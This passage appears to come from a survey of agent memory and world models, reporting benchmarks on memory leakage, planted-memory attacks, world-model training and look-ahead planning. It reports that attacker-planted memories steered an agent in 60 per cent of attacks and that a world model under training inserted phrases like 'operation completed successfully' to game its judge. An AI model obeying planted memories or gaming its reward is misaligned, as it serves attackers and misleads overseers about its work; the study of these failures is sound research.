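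No system led on every workload. Zep, which stores dated facts in a graph, was correct most often on LongMemEval, and MemOS had the most exact matches on LoCoMo. Two members of the team that ran the comparison work for MemTensor and helped write the paper that introduced MemOS, so its good results need independent confirmation. The most accurate systems were also slow. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines several accuracy measures, Zep and Cognee, another graph-based system, scored above 84 but took roughly two minutes or more per question. MemoryOS scored 82 and took 29 seconds, while LightMem scored 48 and took under four seconds.

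### Leaks, planted memories and the cost of filters

An agent with a memory can also reveal information it should withhold. Goel and colleagues had the agent draft 729 messages, such as emails and chat replies, with a memory that held details both suitable and unsuitable for the recipient. A message to a hotel, for instance, might need the guest's arrival date but not their medical history. The harness searched the memory and put what it found into the prompt. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the messages.

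| Memory | Revealed a private detail | Helpful | Helpful and revealed nothing private |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7 | 94.8 | 26.8 |
| MilaMem | 57.6 | 74.9 | 30.9 |
| MilaMem with a filter | 31.8 | 70.1 | 46.0 |

HippoRAG 2 made the agent much more helpful, but nearly three quarters of its messages revealed something private. When messages had to be both helpful and discreet, the agent did better with no memory than with any of the five memory systems alone. The privacy labels came from a synthetic dataset and the team did not check them, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large.

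The filter is a second language model that reads each retrieved memory and withholds sensitive ones unless the task clearly needs them. It cut the share of messages containing a leak by almost half, but helpfulness fell by 4.8 points, and the share of suitable details that the agent included fell from 63.1 to 57.5 per cent.

Filters also help against memories that an attacker has planted to steer the agent later. The agent with MilaMem followed the planted memory in 60 per cent of 360 attacks without a filter, and in 11.4 per cent with one filter on what it stored and another on what it recalled. The team developed these filters with examples from the same benchmark, so the filters may do worse against attacks unlike those examples.

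Users can also say what they don't want an assistant to keep. In another test, a filter enforced rules such as one against storing health information. Each rule banned one of 12 kinds of fact, and the filter blocked 81 of 96 banned facts. It also blocked 164 of the 1,056 facts that the user had allowed, so only a third of the facts it blocked were banned. Most of the mistakes involved facts that look sensitive regardless of the rule. For example, the filter blocked government ID details in 62 of the 88 cases where they were allowed. The filter was GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model might follow the user's rule more closely. However, every extra check adds to the time and cost of using the memory.

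## How world models are built and used by agents

A memory holds what has already happened. On Wednesday, the coding agent needed to know what would happen next if it ran its index command. A world model answers this kind of question with a probability distribution over the agent's next observation, given the history and the proposed action *a*ᵢ:

*p*(*o*ᵢ | *o*₀, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ)

Some researchers have the model predict a reward as well, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *World Models*.

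### The hidden state behind the text

The history is only partial evidence about the environment. The environment's *state* includes files, running processes and database rows that the agent may never have looked at. This is called *partial observability*. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state but may print nothing. A model that correctly predicts the empty output but then loses track of the deletion will be wrong several steps later, when the agent lists the folder and the file is missing.

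A good prediction therefore averages over the states *s* that the history *h* leaves open:

*p*(*o* | *h*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s* | *h*) *p*(*o* | *s*, *a*)

Suppose the history leaves a 70 per cent chance that a settings file exists, and the agent proposes to print it. The world model should assign a probability of 70 per cent to the file's contents being printed and 30 per cent to an error message. A language model that writes out a single prediction predicts only one of these outcomes.

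The prompt may also lack the relevant facts. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment can be too large for a prompt, so the model works from an extract that may omit what the prediction depends on. If the extract doesn't give the size of the orders table, for example, the model can only guess whether building an index on it will take four seconds or forty minutes.

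### Prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval

The easiest way to get a world model is to prompt a language model to act as one. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced RAP, a system that does this. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the model proposes a move and then, under a different prompt, describes the new arrangement. RAP needs no further training because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, the model has already learned some of this ability from next-token prediction. But training on a lot of text about databases may still teach a model nothing about one company's order service.

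Fine-tuning can teach a model how an environment responds to actions, using recorded examples that each contain a history, an action and the real result. WebDreamer, a planning system for web agents described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), first used a prompted model to simulate websites. Its developers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million synthesised web interactions. This model performed about as well as GPT-4o, and better after more training on the sites it had to simulate.

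A third approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and looks up similar cases. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a design from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026). The harness stores up to 100 real transitions, each consisting of an action and the observations before and after it. For a new candidate action, it retrieves up to five transitions with similar actions and puts them in the predictor's prompt. The prompt also includes up to eight rules about what actions do and do not change, for instance that opening a drawer does not move objects elsewhere in the room. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the language model may write one new rule. The rules are included because a language model asked what will change tends to predict too many changes, and the prompt includes an instruction to filter out the spurious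 ones.

The search compares actions only by their words, dividing the number of distinct words two actions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. For the candidate "open drawer 1", the stored actions "open drawer 2" and "open fridge 1" both score 2/4, although "open drawer 2" is probably the better guide.

### Memento 3: a world model written as code

A world model can also be an ordinary program. In *MEMENTO 3*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write such programs for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent's language model, Claude Opus 5, writes its current hypotheses about the game in a plain-English rulebook. It then turns the rulebook into Python code that takes a state and an action and returns the next screen, a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells.

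Before the agent can plan with the program, the harness replays every recorded action through it. Every cell of every predicted screen must match the real one, and the language model must also judge that the code follows the rulebook. A planner then searches inside the program for moves that lead to the goal. The agent makes these moves one at a time in the real game and stops at the first wrong prediction, which it uses to revise the rulebook or the code. Replay also helps with partial observability. In one game, where fog hides much of the map, the program can run the recorded moves from the start to keep track of things the latest screen no longer shows.

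A program can reproduce the whole record and still be wrong. If every wall seen so far stands in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the evidence equally well. Zhao and colleagues have the model prefer simpler rules. In a variant tested on one game, they kept two programs with different hypotheses and let each guide some of the exploration, and the agent needed 597 actions instead of 899.

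The main version cleared all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, 44 per cent of the human total. A rival system that also wrote and checked Python models needed 8,347. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that strong models now come close to the maximum on the public games under several designs, so the result doesn't show how much their own design helps. Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's standard harness scored about 41 out of 100 for efficiency, against 100 for the full system, but the entire harness differs between the two. In a narrower test that removed only the rulebook and kept the program, the agent still cleared all three games, with 677 actions instead of 617. The rulebook seems to help a little, at least in games that the agent can solve anyway.

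### Looking ahead before acting

The most direct use of a world model is to compare actions before taking one. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the result of each, a scorer rates the predicted results, and the harness executes the action with the best score.

RAP extends this to many steps by feeding each predicted state back into the model to predict the next. It chooses which sequences to explore using Monte Carlo tree search, which focuses mostly on the branches that have scored well so far. The whole search takes place in predicted text, which is useful on the web because an agent exploring real pages has to click, look and go back, and it can't undo a purchase. WebDreamer simulates the clicks instead. Its results were competitive with those of tree search on real pages, and it was four to five times more efficient.

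WebDreamer prompts a language model to judge its predictions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes another web agent, by Chae and colleagues, that uses a trained scorer instead. Each step's training label is its position as a fraction of a recorded run, so the third step of twelve is labeled 0.25.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, by Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), describes an agent that combines look-ahead with rules it writes for itself. The agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, starts with only a list of the available actions. During a game, it predicts the result of each move and picks the best. Between games, it revises its rules and a separate set of strategy notes. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, also updates its weights at this stage. The agent reached success rates of 54 per cent on a small version of Minesweeper, 84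 per cent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97 per cent on Frozen Lake, a navigation game.

On Minesweeper, the untrained model won only 26 per cent of games even with the true rules in its prompt. Only the agent that wrote its own rules was trained, so this comparison doesn't show that self-written rules are better than true ones. An excerpt from that agent's rulebook even states, wrongly, that a winning board has no covered cells left, when in fact the mines stay covered. The ablation is more informative. The agent hardly improved without written rules, and with rules that it wrote once and never revised, it improved at first and then got worse.

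Lu, Gao and colleagues score up to eight candidates at each step. A language model gives each predicted outcome a cost *C* from 0 to 100, and the harness turns the costs into weights:

*w*ₖ = exp(−*C*ₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−*C*ⱼ/λ)

A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring candidate, while a large one spreads it more evenly. In a final call, the language model receives the predictions and weights and chooses an action, which need not be one of the candidates. With Google's Gemma 4 as the language model, the agent completed 65.7 per cent of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, compared with 20.1 per cent for ReAct, a standard agent that proposes a single action. But the new agent still completed 60.4 per cent with only one candidate per step, which leaves nothing to compare. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the design, such as the extra reasoning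 calls, the revised prompts and the memory. The full method is also slow, at 6.7 seconds per step against 0.5.

### Choosing between two index commands

Suppose the coding agent's database is PostgreSQL, and the agent can use either of two commands for Wednesday's repair. The ordinary command builds the index quickly but blocks new orders while it runs. The other command adds the word CONCURRENTLY. It lets orders through but takes longer, and if it fails, it leaves an unusable index that someone has to remove. The probabilities and costs below are invented.

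| Command | Predicted outcome | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | New orders stall for several minutes | 0.9 | 60 |
| Ordinary build | The build ends before anyone notices | 0.1 | 5 |
| Concurrent build | Orders continue and the index works | 0.8 | 10 |
| Concurrent build | The build fails and needs cleaning up | 0.2 | 40 |

The expected cost is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 for the ordinary build and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 for the concurrent build, so the agent should choose the concurrent build. With λ = 10, the value that Lu, Gao and colleagues use, the formula gives the concurrent build 98 per cent of the weight.

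The probabilities don't have to be very accurate. If *q* is the chance that an ordinary build stalls orders, its expected loss is 60*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which exceeds 16 whenever *q* is above 0.2. A model that estimated *q* at 0.5 would be far off but would lead to the same choice. A model that omitted the fact that ordinary builds block orders might put *q* near zero, and the agent would then run the harmful command.

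What the model predicts matters just as much. PostgreSQL prints CREATE INDEX when either command succeeds, so a world model could predict that output perfectly without helping the agent choose between them. The commands differ in their effect on the order service, so the model has to describe the service's state or predict what the agent would see in the order log a minute later.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: training and simulation at scale

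*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two world models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. They simulate seven domains: web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools connected through MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to outside services. For phones, websites and desktops, the models read and write text descriptions of the screen.

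The team collected more than 10 million trajectories, which are records of actions and the environment's responses, from its own machines, public logs and earlier work on agents. Training had three stages. In the first, the models learned to predict the recorded responses and also trained on specialist texts in fields such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tool responses repeat the request, so the team left most of the repeated text out of the training error but kept it in the history. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach the models to reason in writing before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three attempts at each example, and the team kept the best one if a judge scored it highly enough.

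The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. A language model scored each prediction on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps, and these scores made up nine tenths of the reward. The rest came from programs that check for exact correctness. These programs helped to counter a form of cheating the team observed, in which the model being trained put praise such as "operation completed successfully" into its predicted output to raise its score.

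A finished world model can serve as a *simulator*, replacing the environment while a separate agent practises through reinforcement learning. Prediction training can also serve as a *warm-up* for the agent itself, which then goes straight to agent tasks. The table shows scores before and after, on scales from 0 to 100, for agents with 35 billion parameters.

| Use | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
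| Simulator, office and computer tasks | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Simulator, office and computer tasks | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Simulator, tools, no instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Simulator, tools, no instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator, tools, with instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Simulator, tools, with instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
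| Simulator, search in invented worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Warm-up | WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Warm-up | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Warm-up | SWE-Bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Warm-up | SWE-Bench Pro | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Warm-up | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Warm-up | QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Warm-up | BFCL v4 | 62.3 | 71.3 |

For the office and computer tasks, the team expanded a small set of real runs into 4,000 simulated ones. An agent that practised the same tasks using a general model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator scored only 66.7 and 47.8. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, and the simulator's quality seems to matter.

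The tool experiments worked well only when the simulator had detailed instructions on how to respond at each turn, which errors to introduce and what final state the task required. The instructions both gave the simulator information about a hidden environment and made the practice harder, so it is unclear which of the two helped the agent.

For web search, the simulator invented fictional worlds, such as a 2029 phone market with models that don't exist, so the agent could not answer from prior knowledge or mistake invented results for real-world facts. On WideSearch, a test of gathering facts from the real web into tables, the agent scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. But the simulator was also designed to leave full answers out of its search results. The agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0, while the agent trained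 with the live engine dropped to 1.5. Shortening real search results might teach the same habit without a world model.

The warm-up gains are more surprising, because the training involved only single predictions and no tool use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes them to better foresight. In one task, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list. Before the warm-up, the model wrongly predicted that changing the routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, the model predicted that the server would reject the recipient before checking the routing, and it fixed the list of recipients instead. Over many such tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent.

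This makes foresight a plausible cause, but the team did not compare the warm-up with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on another task. The gains also look larger because the team started from an internal version of Qwen3.5 that had less training than the public one. After the warm-up, the internal version scored 64.9 on Claw-Eval, slightly below the public version's 65.4 without it.

### Prediction as an extra task during training

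Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, ran the kind of control that is missing there. Their method, PaW, takes advantage of the fact that reinforcement learning already produces records of actions and results. Ordinary training uses the actions and rewards but does not train the model to predict the observations. PaW adds a second term to the training error:

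*L* = *L*(actions) + λ *L*(observations)

The same model learns to choose actions and to predict what follows them. The weight on prediction, λ, is 1 minus the agent's average reward on the task as a fraction of the maximum, so prediction counts most on tasks where the agent does worst. Training takes about 2 per cent longer. After training, the agent chooses actions without making predictions, so running it takes no extra compute.

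Observations contain many tokens that no model could predict, such as those in random product codes. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, weights a token's effect on the model by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. An unpredictable token with *p* = 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 0.99. PaW uses a loss that weights tokens by *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.01 for that token, and ignores tokens that the model already predicts fairly well.

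The table gives success rates, in per cent, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| With PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW, observations shuffled among actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW, random tokens as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |
| PaW, with cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.2 |

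Shuffling the observations removes most of the benefit. It keeps the amount and style of text the same but breaks the link between an action and its result, so this is good evidence that the model gains from learning what its actions do. The gain is smaller for a larger model. With 7 billion parameters, it is 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. The largest gain was on WebShop, where a Llama model that almost never earned a reward in ordinary training went from 4.0 to 62.2 per cent, presumably because prediction gave it something to learn from when nearly every attempt failed. Lu, Lin and colleagues did not test harder tasks such as software engineering. *Model What Matters* (2026) extends the idea by training only on the parts of an observation that bear on the agent's next response.

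### What a world model can leave out

These models don't have to represent the agent that uses them. The proposed action is an input, so the model doesn't need to predict or explain it. For example, the ordinary index command blocks new orders whether the coding agent, an engineer or an intruder runs it, and regardless of why. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) therefore treats models of agents and models of the world separately.

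Lu, Gao and colleagues give their predictor the task, the current observation, the candidate action, similar transitions and the rules. The prompt does not identify the model that proposed the action or show how often that model's proposals work. Lessons about good and bad proposals go into a separate memory, which the predictor does not use. RAP does use information about the agent, since an action's score includes how likely the model was to choose it, but this affects only the score, not the predicted state.

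A world model can include the agent's body and leave out whatever controls it. Zhao and colleagues' system also learned the video game Pong and won all three test games 21–0. Its program predicts the ball, both paddles and the opponent's movements. It represents the agent's own paddle as an object that moves in a certain way for each button, and doesn't need to represent how the agent chooses the button.

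Co-training teaches one set of weights both to choose actions and to predict their results, but the prediction target is still the environment's output. Predicting the agent's own next action, *p*(*a* | *h*), is a different task, and so is predicting the network's own hidden states, which some researchers train networks to do.

A world model may still learn facts about the agent when they help with prediction. The history contains the agent's earlier actions, and a forecast ten steps ahead depends on what the agent will do in between. In search simulations, Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning sometimes separates information the agent already has from what the search results should reveal. But accurate single-step forecasts are not evidence that a world model has learned about the agent. The coding agent could have a perfect model of PostgreSQL and still be unable to estimate how likely it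 is to notice that a concurrent build has failed.

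## How world models are tested, and whether agents benefit

An engineer could test a world model of the order database for step accuracy, consistency over a rollout, and usefulness to the agent. To test step accuracy, the engineer could check whether the model correctly predicts the output of the next command. To test consistency, the engineer could have the coding agent work out a whole repair inside the model, then run the same commands on the real database and see whether they still work. To test usefulness, the engineer could give the agent the model and count how many more repairs succeed. A world model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

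### Predicting a single step

The usual measure of step accuracy is *exact match*, the share of steps where the predicted observation is identical to the real one. The model receives the true history before each prediction, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models' predictions in five text environments. ALFWorld, the science game SciWorld and the adventure game TextWorld have fixed rules, while WebShop and StableToolBench, a collection of software tools, are more open-ended. With three worked examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted 77 per cent of steps in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in WebShop. A model with only 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded runs, reached 99.9 and 79 per cent.

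Those high scores come from environments that the small model had trained on. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 items from software, business tools, games, science and dialogue. Each item gives a history and one action, and the model has to predict the response. The researchers executed the actions to get the right answers. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6 per cent of the items, and no other model passed more than 28.1 per cent. Qwen-AgentWorld, a specialised world model, passed 14.5 per cent.

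Average success was 43.5 per cent when the action changed nothing, about 27 per cent when it changed only objects named in the action, and 5.1 per cent when it also changed other objects. The last figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of tracking side effects, because nearly all the items in that group are synthetic audits with long histories and long answers, and one wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong. Refusals also lower some scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 45 per cent of the items it answered but only 26.4 per cent overall, because its provider's safeguards blocked the rest.

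Saban and colleagues read some of the failures and found that models often applied the rules correctly to the wrong hidden state. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player would craft an item, although the player had used up the crafting quota eleven turns earlier. *CivWorldBench* (2026) reports a related weakness in simulated worlds with many agents, where models extrapolated trends well but simulated causes poorly.

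### From single steps to rollouts

In a rollout, each predicted observation becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, a 20-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

But errors often cluster. A model that gets every step right on 95 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong on the other five also has a step accuracy of 95 per cent, yet 95 per cent of its rollouts are wholly correct. One error can cause others, as when a model loses track of a deleted file. These later errors make a bad rollout worse but don't change the share of rollouts that are wholly correct, which depends only on how often the model is right when it has made no mistake so far.

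Some prediction errors don't affect whether a plan works. In TextWorld, the fine-tuned model predicted 71 per cent of observations exactly. If errors were independent, about 3 per cent of ten-step rollouts would match at every step. Yet plans made inside the model worked in the real game almost as often as plans made in the game itself. One reason is that exact match counts a correct description as wrong if the wording differs.

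Li and colleagues tested whole rollouts by having agents attempt tasks inside the world model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is the success rate on replay divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. The table gives averages over seven agents, with success rates in per cent.

| Environment | Exact match, one step | Success in the real environment | Success in the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
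|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

StableToolBench is missing because its tasks have only one step. The fine-tuned model matched 49 per cent of its responses.

Step accuracy is higher in WebShop than in TextWorld, but the consistency ratio is much lower, at 0.56 for GPT-4o. The agent bought the right product in 29.4 per cent of tasks in the real shop and 17.4 per cent in the simulated one, and 16.5 per cent of its simulated runs worked on replay. A later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the consistency ratio differently, as the share of plans successful in the model that also succeed in reality. On that definition, GPT-4o's figure could be as high as 95 per cent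 (16.5 out of 17.4). The simulated shop's main fault was apparently making the tasks harder, and perhaps very few of the plans that worked in it failed in the real shop.

The model's errors were mostly in search results, because it could not predict what the shop's catalogue contained. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Much of the drift therefore came from missing facts about the catalogue, and the model seems to have simulated the shop's workings well enough. An agent could search the real shop, which does no harm, and simulate only the steps that follow.

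The same world model can be reliable for one agent and unreliable for another. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game inside the world model, but only 69 per cent of those runs worked when replayed in the real game. The world model had learned from GPT-4o's runs, and weaker agents try actions that rarely appear in them. Training on the same total number of runs, but from four different agents, raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio in SciWorld from 0.49 to 0.81.

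### Scoring a prediction by the decision it leads to

If a predicted shop page leaves out only the product the agent wants, most of the text is right, but the agent can't complete its task. A page that leaves out several irrelevant products has more errors but does no harm. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard measure of word overlap ranked such pages the wrong way round, giving 0.96 to pages missing the target product and 0.80 to pages missing irrelevant ones.

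They propose to score a prediction by whether an agent would make the same decision as in the real environment. Comparing every possible action is impractical, so they use the action *a*\* that came next in a recorded run. A fixed language model, the *reference agent*, rates how likely that action is after the real observation *s* and after the predicted observation *ŝ*, given the history *h*:

*R* = −|ℓ(*a*\* | *h*, *ŝ*) − ℓ(*a*\* | *h*, *s*)|

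Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens, and the best possible score is zero. A page without the target product makes clicking on that product very unlikely, so it scores badly. A page that makes the right choice too obvious also scores lower. But the score is based on only one action, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the agent would choose the same way.

Huang and colleagues took the world models from *From Word to World* and trained them further with this score as the reward. They then measured a stricter *pairwise* consistency ratio, the share of the tasks an agent solves in the real environment that it still solves on replay. With one of the retrained models, this ratio in WebShop rose from 0.35 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o. However, those agents had solved only 29 and 38 of the 200 tasks in the real environment, so the gains amount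 to four and three tasks. The reference agent was also Qwen3-8B, and with two other reference agents, Qwen3-8B's gain shrank to one task or none. Still, the ratio did not fall in any of the 16 combinations of agent, environment and world model in the main comparison.

The new reward made a bigger difference when the researchers used the world model to evaluate weak agents. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved none of 200 games in the real TextWorld environment. It appeared to solve 85 inside the original world model and 19 inside the retrained one. The reward made little difference to planning. Qwen3-8B completed 14.5 per cent of WebShop tasks without looking ahead, 24.0 per cent with the original world model and 25.5 per cent with the retrained one.

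### Agents with an exact simulator

Even a world model that makes no errors may not help an agent that uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images. Four of the tasks required actions: crossing a frozen lake, navigating a house, controlling a robot arm and playing Sokoban. In these tasks, the world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact. The agent could try an action in the copy before taking it for real, or ignore the copy.

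The table shows average success on these four tasks with and without access to the simulator. The last column gives the share of attempts in which the agent called the simulator at least once. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Attempts that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
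| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. The abstract reports losses of up to 5 per cent, but Maverick lost 8 percentage points. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen-lake task rose from 77 to 89 per cent with the simulator.

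The other four tasks were sets of questions about images, such as how a scene would look from another angle. The simulator for these tasks was Wan2.1, a video generator. Five of the models used it for fewer than 1 per cent of questions, and average accuracy never changed by more than a point. GPT-5 never used it, yet its scores on all four sets changed by a point, so changes of that size may well be due to chance.

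Qian and colleagues report that agents misused a simulator's predictions about 15 per cent of the time, though they classified these cases partly with GPT-4o. Some agents misread what the simulator showed. Others kept replanning without making progress, or used the simulator only to confirm a guess that was already wrong. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that the calls caused the failures, since a struggling agent has more reason to call it.

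Average performance fell on every task when agents had to simulate before acting. Part of the drop may come from the published procedure, in which each simulation uses one of a limited number of turns, leaving fewer for real moves.

### Newer models, fixed planners and training

In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) removed the model's choice of when to simulate. At each of 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld, a harness gave the model four possible actions, each with a note about its outcome. The model rated the actions one at a time, and the harness picked the highest-rated. Only the content of the notes varied. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the harness picked the best action.

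| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True observations, shuffled among the actions | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |

Accurate predictions clearly helped all three models here, so the poor results with an exact simulator don't mean that language models cannot use foresight. The harness showed the model one prediction for every option, so the model never had to decide whether to ask for one. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the harness may not explain the whole difference in results.

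The models' own simulations did not improve these single decisions, which depended mostly on whether an action would work at all. The models either predicted this wrongly or already got it right without simulating. In one case, Llama was at a rubbish bin and evaluated going to that same bin. Its simulation predicted that it would arrive and find the CD it needed, so it rated this useless move above picking up the CD. The real response would have been "Nothing happens." Simulations written by the stronger Qwen model raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points, presumably because they contained knowledge that Llama lacked.

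Over whole games, however, Qwen's own simulations raised its success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, about the same as true observations did (88.8 per cent), even though two thirds of the target objects it imagined were not there. Notes that only recalled what the agent had last seen in each place gave two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation helps mainly by restating what the agent already knows when it has to choose. A developer may therefore credit a world model with a gain that comes from the reminder.

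Training can also make a simulator more useful. *WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026) trained an agent to operate Android phones. The agent practised entirely inside a world model that generated an image of the next screen, and it could call the same model while reasoning. It was based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that called the exact simulator least often in the action tasks above. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 22.4 per cent of tasks alone, 28.7 per cent when a harness simulated its options, and 39.8 per cent after training. The reward favoured successful runs with fewer simulator calls and penalised failed runs more if they had made few calls. Training also gave the agent practice at phone tasks, so better foresight accounts for only part of the final gain. A similar agent trained without a world model scored 30.8 per cent.

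*Internalizing the Future* (2026) reports that agents trained only to write predictions can learn to produce forecasts that look plausible but are often poorly grounded or misleading. Its remedy is to train the model on prediction first, then reward accurate forecasts and calibrated confidence as well as success at the task. Another option is to show the agent only some of the predictions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, these predictions changed the agent's intended action on 5 to 17 per cent of the steps where it saw them, and performance stayed the same or improved.

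### Choosing AI experiments on a fixed budget

Prediction should be most useful when trying an action takes a lot of time or computing power. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 AI experiments that had taken an average of about 65 hours on an H100 processor. Each experiment tested a change to how a model was trained or run. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effect of new changes, with or without records of past experiments in its prompt.

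In one test, Opus 5 chose three of every 16 candidate experiments to run. For a small language model called OLMo3-100M, the researchers measured how much improvement was lost when the choices missed the best candidate. The loss is in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Random choices lost 0.0132, Opus 5 without records lost 0.0028, and Opus 5 with records lost 0.0007. General knowledge therefore removed about four fifths of the loss from random choice, and the records removed three quarters of the rest.

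A longer test ran for eight rounds, each with 16 new candidates and three choices, making 24 experiments in total. With 244 records from the same set-up, the best improvement found was 15.8 per cent larger than without records, on average over five trials. Records from four other set-ups gave an advantage of 11.6 per cent. But the total of 24 excludes the past experiments, of which there were about ten times as many. The method suits a laboratory that already has such records, but the test doesn't show that it would be worth running experiments just to produce them.

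Better predictions did not always lead to better choices. In experiments on making a model run faster, Opus 5 with records ranked the candidates more accurately than a simple method that averages similar past experiments (a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.62). Yet its three choices fell 2.5 tokens per second short of the best candidate, while the simple method's choices fell 1.6 short. Most of the ranked candidates are experiments that nobody would run, so a few mistakes near the top can outweigh accuracy elsewhere.

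## Agents with built-in self-models, and what removing them shows

An engineer can switch off a monitor, memory or world model in a harness, but not whatever the language model has learned about its own workings. That knowledge, if there is any, is spread through billions of weights that also serve other functions, and the makers of commercial models rarely let outsiders alter those weights. Some researchers therefore build much smaller agents in which one part of the network is designed to represent the agent's own state. They can delete that part, feed it noise, or train a matching agent without it.

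These agents are small networks that each learn one simple game from scratch. Unlike language models, they cannot read instructions and have no knowledge from human text. They have to learn from their rewards what a signal means, whereas a language model can act on a written warning the first time it reads one. A finding about how training affects a self-monitoring part may therefore not hold for a harness that writes a monitor's verdict into a prompt.

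### Modules that the agent ignored

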